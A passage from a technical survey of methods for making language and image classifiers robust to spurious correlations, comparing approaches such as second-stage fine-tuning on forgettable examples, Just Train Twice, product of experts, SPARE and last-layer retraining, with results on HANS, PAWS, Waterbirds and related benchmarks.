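
| Model | QQP | PAWS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 90.9 → 89.0 | 34.5 → 48.8 | 86.1 → 87.2 | 57.7 → 61.0 |
| BERT-Large | 91.2 → 88.3 | 36.0 → 54.4 | 86.9 → 86.5 | 59.7 → 67.8 |
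| XLNet-Base | 90.9 → 88.2 | 37.1 → 55.2 | 86.4 → 87.5 | 63.9 → 67.8 |
| XLNet-Large | 89.2 → 87.8 | 48.4 → 65.2 | 88.2 → 88.7 | 68.8 → 75.3 |

Larger models were more robust before the second fine-tuning but still benefited from it. On HANS, XLNet-Large improved from 76.1% to 83.1% on average, and its best run reached 86.8%. The gains on PAWS were the largest, but BERT-Base still got more than half of the pairs wrong.

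FEVER is the only task where accuracy on the ordinary test data usually rose as well. For BERT-Base on the first version of FEVER-Symmetric, the standard deviations were 1.3 points before the second stage and 1.4 after. On a second version of the test, accuracy rose from 64.7% (± 1.1) to 67.0% (± 1.5), a less clear gain. The main baseline, confidence regularisation from *Mind the Trade-off* (2020), gained less on the first version, rising from 57.9% to 60.5%, even though it used a biased model designed for FEVER.

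### Why a few minority examples are enough

The method assumes that BERT can learn something general from the minority examples in its training set. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues tested this assumption in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020). In MNLI, they counted 727 pairs in which the second sentence uses only words from the first but does not follow from it. McCoy and colleagues, counting differently, found 261. In QQP, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues counted 247 pairs of questions with exactly the same words but different meanings.

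Tu and colleagues then removed MNLI examples not labelled "entails", starting with those with the highest word overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell steadily. When they had removed 6.4%, most pretrained models were close to random guessing, no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of random examples did not reduce accuracy. Pretraining therefore allowed the models to generalise from a small number of such examples in the fine-tuning data, but did not teach them to handle these sentences without any examples.

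The second stage makes these examples a larger share of the training data. If all 727 were among the 63,390 bag-of-words forgettable examples, their share would rise from 0.19% to 1.15%.

Tu and colleagues also found that BERT learns minority examples slowly. Its accuracy on MNLI stopped improving after about three epochs, but its accuracy on HANS rose until around the tenth. The training loss on minority examples took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. However, a longer first stage does not explain the score of 70.5% after a second stage, because BERT averaged only 62.5% on HANS with up to 20 epochs of training, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points.

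Training on related tasks at the same time is a stronger alternative. When Tu and colleagues added other sentence-pair datasets, BERT reached 68.2% on HANS and 45.9% on PAWS, close to the results of the second stage. MNLI accuracy fell by 0.8 points, and QQP accuracy rose slightly to 91.3%. This approach needs more labelled data and still depends on minority examples in the original dataset. Removing 228 of them from QQP lowered PAWS accuracy from 45.9% to 38.2%, while removing 228 random examples lowered it to 44.3%.

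Some minority examples are harder to learn from than others. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models directly on about 12,000 examples from each challenge set. The models quickly reached 100% on HANS, which is generated from a few templates, but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS, whose sentences are longer and more varied. The few hundred relevant examples in QQP are probably too few for this task, however much weight they receive.

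### Why a weak scoring model works better

BERT's own forgettable examples also improved robustness, but less than those of the small models. In the 2019 experiments they raised accuracy on HANS to 70.8%, compared with 73.7% for the bag-of-words examples and 74.0% for the BiLSTM examples. Accuracy on MNLI was also slightly lower. BERT forgets fewer examples, so the size of the set could have explained the difference. But when Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues reduced the bag-of-words set to the size of BERT's, it still worked significantly better, so the difference comes from which examples each set contains.

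The bag-of-words formula helps explain why. Take the pair "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors". The two sentences contain the same words, so $p = h$ and the classifier receives

$$[\,p,\; p,\; 0,\; p \odot p\,].$$

The model would receive exactly the same input if the first sentence were paired with itself, in which case the correct answer is "entails", so it cannot get both pairs right. Since high overlap usually means entailment in MNLI, the model will tend to get the minority example wrong, and that example will end up in the forgettable set.

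BERT can distinguish the two pairs. It can learn many minority examples in the first few epochs and never forget them, so they are not in its forgettable set. The examples in that set are more likely to be difficult for another reason, such as a wrong label or an ambiguous sentence. This account is plausible, but Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues did not measure how many of BERT's forgettable examples have wrong labels.

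Sanh and colleagues found the same contrast between weak and strong models. On the half of HANS where word overlap gives the right answer, TinyBERT scored 99.8% and BERT 98.1%. On the other half, TinyBERT scored 0.4% and BERT 26.7%. The weak model almost always followed the overlap rule, so its errors are a good way to find examples that break the rule.

A weak model does not always score examples well. Ranking by variability, for instance, failed with the TinyBERT that Du and colleagues used. A more specialised model can also do better than a generic weak one. *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) reports that its "bias experts" separated majority from minority examples in MNLI more clearly than Sanh and colleagues' weak model did. A BERT trained using these experts improved from 52.4% to 83.7% on the HANS pairs where reordering the words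 changes the meaning. On pairs where the second sentence is an unbroken string of words from the first but does not follow from it, accuracy rose only from 10.0% to 26.4%.

### Training on forgettable examples alone

The first stage, fine-tuning on the full dataset, is essential. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on only the forgettable examples and compared the results with those from random subsets of the same size.

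| Training data | Examples | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT's forgettable examples | 17,748 | 49.6% (± 0.2) | 37.9% (± 1.3) |
| Random | 17,748 | 74.7% (± 0.4) | 50.8% (± 0.2) |
| BiLSTM's forgettable examples | 46,740 | 66.7% (± 0.9) | 54.0% (± 0.6) |
| Random | 46,740 | 78.8% (± 0.4) | 51.3% (± 0.6) |
| Bag-of-words forgettable examples | 63,390 | 68.2% (± 0.8) | 55.4% (± 1.4) |
| Random | 63,390 | 79.9% (± 0.4) | 51.8% (± 0.2) |
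| All | 392,702 | 84.5% (± 0.1) | 63.1% (± 1.2) |

The two figures in the first row may be swapped. The text of the 2021 version gives the MNLI accuracy as 37.9%, and the 2019 version reports 38.9% on MNLI and 48.8% on HANS. Either way, training on BERT's own forgettable examples gives far lower accuracy on MNLI than training on a random subset, and no higher accuracy on HANS.

One likely reason is that the selection reverses the spurious correlation. If most of the remaining high-overlap pairs are not entailments, a model trained only on this subset can learn to treat overlap as evidence against entailment, which is wrong for most ordinary examples. Label errors also make up a larger share of a small, difficult subset than of the full dataset. If the model is first trained on all the data, the same examples can correct its existing rule instead of forming a new one.

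Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues contrast this result with the finding by Toneva and colleagues that networks can train without many unforgettable images. But Toneva and colleagues could remove 30% of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy, while the forgettable sets here leave out a much larger share of MNLI, between 84% and 95%.

### Where the second stage did not help

Fine-tuning a second time on examples that are forgettable for a bag-of-words model did not improve the performance of MNLI-trained models on a collection of stress tests, AdversarialNLI, or the "hard" subset of MNLI, which consists of pairs that a model cannot classify correctly from the second sentence alone.

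For the hard subset, Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues built another scoring model, a BiLSTM given only the second sentence. Fine-tuning on this model's forgettable examples raised BERT's accuracy from 76.5% to 78.0%, averaged over five seeds. They conclude that simple models can find the examples that contradict a strong feature such as word overlap, but that finding the examples that contradict a weaker feature requires a scoring model built for that feature. A practitioner would then have to know the weaker feature in advance, which the method was meant to avoid.

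There may also have been less to gain, because BERT was already fairly robust to cues in the second sentence alone. *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (2020) puts it about four points below its estimated upper bound for these cues, and notes that it was more vulnerable to word overlap. Sanh and colleagues' TinyBERT did rely on second-sentence cues, since its accuracy fell from 66.9% on MNLI to 46.7% on the hard subset. Yet training BERT to correct TinyBERT's errors left its accuracy on the hard subset almost unchanged, at 76.5% compared with 77.0%. Examples that contradict a feature used by the scoring model help only if the final model relies on that feature too.

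Different pretrained models rely on different features. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used a language model to remove suspected features from MNLI sentence pairs without changing the relation between the sentences, then checked whether the classifier's prediction changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten features tested, and RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining, relied on six. BERT used features associated with contradiction that did not affect RoBERTa. A set of forgettable examples that helps one model may therefore be less useful for another.

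### New knowledge or a moved threshold

A higher score on HANS does not necessarily mean that BERT has learned more about sentence structure. For HANS, researchers merge MNLI's three labels into two, and the usual rule is to answer "entails" if the model gives that label a probability $s$ above 0.5. With a different threshold $\tau$, accuracy on HANS is

$$\text{acc}(\tau) = \tfrac{1}{2}P(s > \tau \mid \text{entails}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s \le \tau \mid \text{does not entail})$$

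Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues varied the threshold and found that BERT could already distinguish real entailments from the other pairs after standard training, but only with a very high threshold, because it gave both kinds a high probability of entailment and the real entailments a somewhat higher one. After the second stage of fine-tuning, the best threshold was 0.5.

If $\tau^*$ is the best threshold for the original model, the improvement on HANS has two parts:

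$$\underbrace{\text{acc}_{\text{before}}(\tau^*) - \text{acc}_{\text{before}}(0.5)}_{\text{moving the threshold}} \;+\; \underbrace{\text{acc}_{\text{after}}(0.5) - \text{acc}_{\text{before}}(\tau^*)}_{\text{separating the pairs better}}$$

The calibration result means that the first part is positive. Someone with some labelled HANS examples could get that part by raising the threshold, without further training. Only the second part would be evidence that BERT had become better at distinguishing the pairs.

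Results on ordinary MNLI data suggest that the change was more than a uniform shift away from "entails". The table splits the development set into examples with above-average and below-average word overlap, and compares BERT before and after the second stage of fine-tuning on bag-of-words forgettable examples.

| Correct label | Word overlap | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entails | high | 89.9% | 85.1% | −4.8 |
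| Entails | low | 76.0% | 73.4% | −2.6 |
| Does not entail | high | 85.5% | 86.9% | +1.4 |
| Does not entail | low | 84.6% | 85.0% | +0.4 |

BERT became less likely to predict entailment, mainly when overlap was high. A uniform shift should have affected entailments with low overlap more, because the original model was less accurate on them and so more of them were probably close to the threshold. On QQP, accuracy also fell more on paraphrases with high overlap (3.6 points) than on those with low overlap (1.5 points).

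BERT therefore seems to have learned to give less weight to word overlap. On HANS, where every pair has high overlap, this would look almost the same as a higher threshold. The change does reduce BERT's reliance on the spurious feature, but BERT could make it without learning who visited whom.

Newer models can still be overconfident on HANS. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested a model with 0.8 billion parameters on 300 HANS pairs. The model was right on 66.3% of them, with an average confidence of 87.6%. Its errors were concentrated on pairs where the second sentence repeats a continuous part of the first but does not follow from it.

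## Giving more weight to examples a first model gets wrong

Some methods train a new model on the whole dataset but give more weight to the examples a first model got wrong, whereas fine-tuning a second time ends with training on only the difficult examples. The reweighting methods differ mainly in how they make the first model rely on the spurious feature and how they turn its errors into weights.

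### Repeating the missed examples

The simplest version comes from Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*:

1. Train a first model in the standard way, but stop after $T$ epochs, before it has fitted the minority examples.
2. Collect the error set $E$, which contains every training example that this model misclassifies.
3. Build a new training set with $\lambda$ copies of each example in $E$ and one copy of every other example.
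4. Train the final model on the new set in the standard way.

The last two steps amount to minimising

$$\lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Suppose a training set has 950 majority and 50 minority examples, and the first model misclassifies 20 of the majority and 40 of the minority. The table shows the effect of $\lambda = 20$, first when all labels are correct and then when 50 further majority examples are mislabelled. The first model gets these 50 wrong too, because their labels contradict the spurious feature.

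| | Examples | Missed | Copies in the new training set | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All labels correct** | | | | |
| Majority | 950 | 20 | 930 + 20 × 20 = 1,330 | 62% |
| Minority | 50 | 40 | 10 + 40 × 20 = 810 | 38% |
| **50 wrong labels** | | | | |
| Majority, correct label | 900 | 20 | 880 + 20 × 20 = 1,280 | 41% |
| Majority, wrong label | 50 | 50 | 50 × 20 = 1,000 | 32% |
| Minority | 50 | 40 | 10 + 40 × 20 = 810 | 26% |

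With correct labels, the minority share rises from 5% to 38%, and 46 copies would make minority and majority examples equally common. With the labelling errors, the minority share reaches only 26%, and wrong labels make up 32% of the training set.

A larger $\lambda$ does not solve the problem. As $\lambda$ grows, the minority share approaches its level in the error set, which is 40 out of 60 (67%) with correct labels and 40 out of 110 (36%) with the label errors. Wrongly labelled examples outweigh the minority examples for any $\lambda$ above 1. The method therefore needs a check for label errors before step 3, such as the outlier filter that Chen and colleagues added.

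Liu and colleagues tested the method on four datasets and chose the settings with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. Each cell gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy.

| | Standard training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO (uses group labels in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3 / 72.6 | 93.3 / 86.7 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
| CelebA | 95.6 / 47.2 | 88.0 / 81.1 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
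| MNLI (negation) | 82.4 / 67.9 | 78.6 / 72.6 | 81.4 / 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 92.6 / 57.4 | 91.1 / 69.3 | 88.9 / 69.9 |

On average, Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between standard training and group DRO. The share ranged from 48% on MNLI to 95% on CivilComments. Liu and colleagues note that on CivilComments, balancing the labels alone does about as well as group DRO.

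The gains look smaller against other baselines. Idrissi and colleagues reached 85.5% on Waterbirds with standard training, only about a point below Just Train Twice. For the worst group of MNLI, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) list 67.5% for Just Train Twice in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, and got 67.4% from ordinary training with balanced classes.

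### What the error set contains

Liu and colleagues used the group labels of the training data to check which examples the first model got wrong (the error set). Recall is the share of the worst group that is in the error set, and precision is the share of the error set that belongs to the worst group.

| | Worst group's share of the training data | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 87.5% | 19.1% |
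| CelebA | 0.9% | 94.7% | 9.4% |
| MNLI | 1.0% | 67.1% | 2.2% |
| CivilComments | 0.9% | 96.9% | 7.8% |

On MNLI, the worst group was only about twice as common in the error set as in the training data overall, which fits the small improvement there. On Waterbirds, the first model missed about 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land.

However, more than half of the Waterbirds error set consists of waterbirds on water, which are majority examples. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first model misclassified them because waterbirds of any kind make up only 23% of the training images. When the researchers removed these examples from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%, so giving them more weight had helped. Part of the method's benefit on this dataset therefore seems to come from balancing the classes, which can be done without training dynamics.

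It mattered little which images were in the error set. When Liu and colleagues replaced each one with a random image from the same group, worst-group accuracy was still 86.0%. The first model therefore helped by changing the proportions of the groups rather than by finding especially informative images.

Updating the error set frequently during training gave worse results than fixing it in advance. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.1% with updates every 10 epochs and 72.1% with updates every 20. With updates every 50 epochs, it was 88.6%, slightly higher than with a fixed set.

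CVaR DRO, an older method, minimises the average loss of whichever fraction of the examples currently has the highest loss. It reached 75.9% on Waterbirds. The share of the worst group that received extra weight fluctuated, and at times fell to 20%. This may be because the model fits the selected examples, which lowers their losses, and other examples replace them before the model has learned anything general from the first ones.

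### Making the first model more biased

The results of Just Train Twice depend on when the first model stops training. On Waterbirds, the final model did well if the first model trained for between 40 and 60 epochs and worse otherwise, partly because a first model that trains for too long memorises the minority examples. Two methods from 2020 try to avoid this by making the first model rely more on the spurious feature.

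Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, train two networks side by side. The biased network minimises the generalised cross-entropy loss. If $p$ is its probability for the correct label, this loss and its gradient are

$$\ell_q = \frac{1 - p^q}{q}, \qquad \nabla \ell_q = p^q\, \nabla(-\log p),$$

where $q$ is between 0 and 1. The factor $p^q$ reduces the influence of examples that the network currently gets wrong. For example, take one example with $p = 0.9$ and another with $p = 0.1$ in a two-label task. Under the usual loss, their pulls are 0.1 and 0.9, so the difficult example pulls nine times as hard. With $q = 0.7$ the pulls are 0.09 and 0.18, a ratio of only two. The network is thus slower to correct its errors and continues to rely on whatever it learned first.

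The second network, the one finally used, minimises the usual loss with a weight on each example:

$$W_i = \frac{\ell_B(i)}{\ell_B(i) + \ell_D(i)}$$

Here $\ell_B$ and $\ell_D$ are the ordinary losses of the biased and debiased networks. If the losses are equal, the weight is 1/2. A minority example with losses of 3.0 and 0.5 gets a weight of 0.86, while a majority example with losses of 0.05 and 0.5 gets 0.09. Both networks update on every mini-batch, so the weights change throughout training.

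Nam and colleagues based the design on loss curves. On coloured MNIST, the loss of the minority examples first rose and began to fall only after the majority loss was close to zero. Fazla and Hashemi later predicted this early pattern with a theorem. When Nam and colleagues reversed the task, so that colour was the target and the digit was the spurious feature, the two curves were almost identical and no debiasing was necessary.

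The gains were largest when minority examples were rarest. When 95% of the training images were majority examples, accuracy rose from 77.6% to 85.4% on test images with every combination of digit and colour equally common. When 99.5% were majority examples, accuracy on the same kind of test set rose from 35.3% to 63.4%, compared with 59.7% for group DRO, which used the group labels. On CelebA, accuracy on minority examples rose from 52.5% to 81.2%, close to group DRO's 83.4%.

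They also collected a more realistic dataset of six actions, with training images that show each action in a typical place, such as diving under water, and test images that show it elsewhere. Accuracy on this dataset rose from 51.9% to 63.0%.

The generalised loss was essential to these results. Training the biased network on the usual loss instead gave 49.9% accuracy on coloured MNIST with 99% majority examples, compared with 50.3% for standard training and 74.0% for the full method. A network with the usual loss learns some of the digits as well as the colours, so its errors are less useful for finding minority examples. Just Train Twice can use the usual loss because it stops the first model early. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, Learning from Failure had lower worst-group accuracy than Just Train Twice on all four datasets, scoring 78.0% on Waterbirds and 58.8% on CivilComments.

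The other approach is to restrict the first model's data. In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) added a code that usually indicated the correct label to 30% of the MNLI training pairs. BERT soon classified nearly every test pair correctly when the code was correct and wrongly when it was misleading.

A copy of the model from that early stage could serve as the first model, but it gave most of its predictions a probability of only about 0.4, too low to separate the examples clearly. Training for several epochs on a very small sample made the model both confident and reliant on the code. For their main experiments, Utama and colleagues therefore trained BERT for three epochs on 2,000 random MNLI pairs, or for four epochs on 500 QQP pairs, and applied it to the rest of the training set. They chose the sample sizes and numbers of epochs so that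 the model was right on 60% to 70% of the unseen training examples and gave over 90% of its predictions a probability above 0.9. This rule requires no challenge set or group labels.

The resulting models were fairly consistent. Across ten random samples of MNLI, they scored 79% to 85% on development examples that a simple overlap-based model could solve, and 56% to 59% on the others. There was a similar gap for cues in the second sentence alone, so the same first model had learned both known spurious features. Occasionally a run learned nothing, which is easy to notice because its accuracy stays at 33%.

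### From errors to a training loss

Utama and colleagues used the first model's probability for the correct label, $b_i$, in three different losses:

- Reweighting multiplies the loss of each example by $1 - b_i$. An example that the first model classifies correctly with 95% probability has a weight of 0.05.
- Product of experts adds the log-probabilities of the two models during training and applies the usual loss to the combined prediction. Only the main model learns, and it makes predictions alone at test time.
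- Confidence regularisation trains the main model to match the probabilities of a teacher, a BERT given standard training. It first makes the teacher's probabilities less extreme on examples where $b_i$ is high, which discourages the main model from being overconfident on them.

The results in brackets come from earlier first models that researchers designed for the known spurious feature. The PAWS results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall for one class.

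| | HANS | FEVER-Symmetric | PAWS, paraphrases | PAWS, not paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 61.5 | 63.1 | 48.7 | 17.6 |
| Reweighting | 68.6 (69.2) | 65.6 (66.5) | 43.7 (49.7) | 69.9 (51.2) |
| Product of experts | 68.5 (67.9) | 65.3 (66.2) | 44.1 (50.3) | 69.4 (61.2) |
| Confidence regularisation | 67.7 (69.1) | 66.1 (66.2) | 49.2 (49.0) | 33.1 (30.9) |

The generic first model was nearly as good as the specialised ones on HANS and FEVER-Symmetric, and it transferred better to other data. With confidence regularisation, it raised accuracy on four other entailment datasets by 0.4 to 3.0 points. The model designed for word overlap lowered accuracy on two of the four.

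The large gains on PAWS came with lower scores on the ordinary QQP development data. With product of experts, F1 on that data fell from 87.9 to 77.4 for paraphrases and from 92.9 to 87.7 for other pairs. Confidence regularisation lowered these scores much less, but also improved results on PAWS much less.

To limit such losses, Utama and colleagues gradually weaken the first model's influence. At training step $t$ they replace its probability $b_{i,j}$ for label $j$ with

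$$\frac{b_{i,j}^{\,\alpha_t}}{\sum_k b_{i,k}^{\,\alpha_t}},$$

and lower $\alpha_t$ steadily from 1 to 0.8. At 0.8, probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 become about 0.83, 0.08 and 0.08. With product of experts, this raised MNLI accuracy from 80.7% to 81.9%, compared with 84.5% for standard training, but lowered HANS accuracy from 68.5% to 66.8%. When $\alpha_t$ fell all the way to zero, which is equivalent to standard training by the end, the benefit on PAWS disappeared. The model could still pick up the spurious feature late in training.

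### Why product of experts differs from reweighting

Sanh and colleagues also used product of experts, with TinyBERT as the weak first model and BERT as the main one. They trained TinyBERT on all of MNLI and relied on its small size to keep it from learning much beyond the spurious features.

For a task with two labels, let $m$ and $w$ be the margins of the main and weak models. The loss and the resulting pull on the main model are

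$$\log\big(1 + e^{-(m+w)}\big), \qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{m+w}}$$

This is the usual loss with the main model's margin shifted by $w$. The table shows the pull when the main model is undecided ($m = 0$) and when it gives the correct label 95% probability ($m = 3$).

| Weak model's probability for the correct label | Pull when main model is undecided | Pull when main model gives the correct label 95% |
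|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The first row is a typical majority example, which the main model can almost ignore. The middle row is the same as standard training. The last row is a clear minority example, where the pull is still 0.50 after the main model has learned the correct answer. Reweighting would reduce the pull to 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. Product of experts therefore trains the main model to be confident enough to outweigh the weak model's error.

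On HANS, the accuracy of Sanh and colleagues' BERT rose from 26.7% to 56.4% on pairs where word overlap gives the wrong answer, but fell from 98.1% to 81.1% on pairs where it gives the right one. Overall HANS accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.8%. As with second-stage fine-tuning, a higher threshold for answering "entails" could explain part of the change. MNLI accuracy fell from 84.5% to 81.4%.

Adding the standard loss with a weight of 0.3 brought MNLI accuracy back to 83.3% and left overall HANS accuracy at 67.9%, but accuracy on the pairs that contradict the overlap rule was only 41.4%. Product of experts raised accuracy on FEVER-Symmetric from 55.1% to 60.0% but lowered it on the ordinary development set from 85.6% to 82.0%.

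This method works badly when the weak model is too strong. When Sanh and colleagues replaced TinyBERT with a 41.4-million-parameter model, the main model scored 97% on the HANS pairs that contradict the overlap rule, 3% on the pairs that follow it, and 28% on MNLI. The larger weak model already classified most training examples correctly with high confidence, so the main model learned almost entirely from the remaining errors and appears to have learned the opposite of the overlap rule. BERT did similarly badly when Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues trained it only on its own forgettable examples.

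These methods also need some minority examples to learn from. In another experiment, Sanh and colleagues added a code for the label to 20,000 MNLI pairs. Product of experts made BERT more robust when the code was right for most examples, but BERT's accuracy with this method also fell as the code became right for nearly all of them.

*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, April 2026) reports almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, but it is weak evidence. Mathew fine-tuned ELECTRA-Small on SNLI, an older dataset of the same kind as MNLI, using a first model that saw only the second sentence of each pair. Accuracy was 89.1%, compared with 89.3% for standard training, and the share of predictions that agreed with the first model fell from 49.9% to 45.0%.

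Despite the title, the method is a form of reweighting. It gives each example a weight proportional to

$$\frac{1}{c_i^{\,1.5} + \epsilon},$$

where $c_i$ is the first model's highest probability for any label and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Because $c_i$ need not belong to the correct label, the formula gives a low weight to examples that the first model gets wrong with high confidence. These are the clearest minority examples, and the other methods give them the most weight.

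The reported numbers also conflict. Mathew lists weights of 2.74 and 0.27 for first-model confidences of 0.38 and 0.91, a tenfold difference, but the formula allows at most a 3.7-fold difference. The first model's accuracy is 57.7% in the text and 45.8% in the results table. The comparison of debiasing strengths is a simulation, and Mathew does not test on HANS. On 150 test pairs with negation and high word overlap, the new model scored 82.7% and the standard one 78.9%, a difference of about six pairs.

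### Clustering early outputs

An example can contradict the spurious feature without being misclassified, and a method that looks only at errors will then miss it. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, compare each example with others of the same class instead. Their method is called SPARE:

1. Train a network in the standard way for one or two epochs, or a few more if it has no pretraining.
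2. Within each class, cluster the examples by the network's outputs. A silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are, determines how many to use.
3. Train a network with mini-batches that contain more examples from small clusters and fewer from large ones.

If example $i$ is in a cluster $V$ of size $|V|$, its sampling probability within the class is proportional to $|V|^{-\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ also depends on the silhouette score. If a class divides into clusters of 475 and 25 examples, half of the sampled examples come from each cluster when $\lambda = 1$, and 95% come from the smaller one when $\lambda = 2$. The dataset does not grow, so training takes no longer than usual, while Yang and colleagues estimate that Just Train Twice takes five to six times as long as standard training.

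The early timing has a theoretical basis. In a wide two-layer network, the contributions of the core and spurious features to the output for class $c$ initially grow in proportion to

$$\lVert v_c \rVert^2\, \frac{n_c}{n} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lVert v_s \rVert^2\, \frac{n_{c,s} - n_{c',s}}{n}$$

Here $\lVert v_c \rVert$ and $\lVert v_s \rVert$ are the sizes of the two features, $n_c$ is the number of examples in the class, and $n_{c,s}$ and $n_{c',s}$ are the numbers of examples with the spurious feature in this class and the other one. For two balanced classes with majority share $\alpha$, the spurious feature grows faster if $\lVert v_s \rVert^2(2\alpha - 1) > \lVert v_c \rVert^2$. Fazla and Hashemi's theorem implies the same condition for a linear model. Yang and colleagues prove that the outputs for majority and minority examples then move apart, provided the majority is large enough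 compared with the minority and the noise.

Yang and colleagues compared how accurately the methods find minority examples in Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs in nine broad classes. They noticed from SPARE's clusters that the network associated green leaves with insects and misclassified many frogs as insects. They then labelled the backgrounds by hand and found that SPARE identified 92.8% of the minority examples and Just Train Twice 82.6%. This comparison may favour SPARE, because the labels describe a feature that its own clusters had revealed. Just Train Twice also mistook many more minority examples for majority ones than SPARE did on the standard benchmarks.

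SPARE's worst-group accuracy after retraining on Restricted ImageNet was 92.3%, compared with 80.8% for standard training and 75.0% for Just Train Twice. The improvement over standard training is in classifying frogs, and the reported frog accuracies are all multiples of 1/26. If the test group has only 26 images, SPARE classified three more of them correctly than standard training did.

The benchmark results are as follows, in worst-group accuracy. The coloured MNIST version has five classes, each with two digits, and 99.5% majority examples.

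| | Coloured MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.0% | 62.6% | 47.7% | 28.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 0.0% | 78.0% | 77.2% | 34.0% |
| Just Train Twice | 74.5% | 83.1% | 81.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | 83.0% | 91.6% | 90.3% | 76.9% |
| Group DRO | 78.5% | 89.9% | 88.9% | 75.2% |

Better detection explains only part of SPARE's advantage. When Yang and colleagues combined SPARE's groups with the repetition step from Just Train Twice, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.2%. This was about three points above Just Train Twice, a difference within the variation between runs. SPARE's sampling added another 5.4 points. The clustering also relied on some group labels, because on the benchmarks Yang and colleagues used the groups in the validation set to choose the epoch at which to cluster.

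Giving heavy weight to a small error set can cause new problems, as results on UrbanCars show. When the first model was trained for one epoch, Just Train Twice lost 8.1 points where only the background was misleading and 13.3 where only the nearby object was. With two epochs, it lost 23.3 and 5.3 points respectively, so it relied less on the object but more on the background. Yang and colleagues attribute this to weaker correlations within the error set, which become stronger when its examples are repeated.

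SPARE lost 5.3 and 3.1 points in these cases, and 8.9 points where both features were misleading. These losses would imply a worst-group accuracy of 87.7% as Yang and colleagues define it, although they report 76.9%. Both figures are far above the 55.8% for Just Train Twice.

### Using examples outside the training set

A first model's errors on its own training data become less informative as it memorises that data. Its predictions for held-out examples avoid this problem. Utama and colleagues already used such predictions when they applied a model trained on 2,000 pairs to the rest of MNLI, and Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) base their method on them in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*. They argue that spurious correlations do the most harm when the network can also memorise the exceptions, because the training loss then reaches zero without the core feature. Their method, memorisation-aware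 training, treats held-out predictions as a signal of memorisation and uses them to shift the model's logits (its raw outputs). Like product of experts, it changes the prediction that enters the loss instead of repeating examples.

LaBonte and colleagues use held-out data in another way, and change only the network's last layer. This approach assumes that standard training has already taught the network the core feature, but that the last layer gives too much weight to the spurious one. An earlier method, deep feature reweighting, retrains the last layer on held-out examples with balanced groups, which requires group labels. LaBonte and colleagues' method, called SELF, selects the examples automatically:

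1. Train a network in the standard way, and save one copy early and another at the end.
2. Apply both copies to a held-out set, which does not need labels at this point.
3. Select the $n$ examples on which their predicted probabilities differ most, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
4. Obtain the class labels of these examples, and fine-tune the last layer of the final network on them with balanced classes.

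The next table compares ways of choosing the examples for the last layer, again by worst-group accuracy.

| Examples used for the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training with balanced classes) | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Whole held-out set, balanced classes | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Random selection | 91.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% |
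| Highest loss in the final network | 92.6% | 83.0% | 62.7% | 72.2% |
| Most disagreement (SELF) | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| Held-out set with balanced groups | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

SELF came close to the version with group labels on every dataset while using less than 3% of the held-out class labels. But LaBonte and colleagues chose its settings with a small set of group labels, and random selection was almost as good on two datasets. In the Waterbirds held-out set, each type of bird is already split equally between the two backgrounds, so nearly any selection should help. Selecting examples by disagreement had a clearer advantage over random selection on MNLI. On CelebA, the results of random selection varied too much between runs for a firm conclusion.

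The results on CivilComments show a limit of error-based methods. Just Train Twice assumes that a model does badly on the worst group early in training and improves later, but LaBonte and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on CivilComments falls during training. Selecting the examples with the highest loss gave a worst-group accuracy of only 62.7%. Disagreement between two copies of a model can identify minority examples whichever copy relies more on the spurious feature, and LaBonte and colleagues prove this for a simplified linear model.

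LaBonte and colleagues also found a method that needs no group labels, even for choosing settings. They trained a network on 95% of the training data and retrained its last layer on the other 5% with balanced classes. Compared with training on all the data with balanced classes, this raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17 points on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, but lowered it on MNLI. The 5% has the same imbalance between groups as the rest, and the researchers could not explain why retraining on it helps.

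## Keeping difficult examples and discarding easy ones

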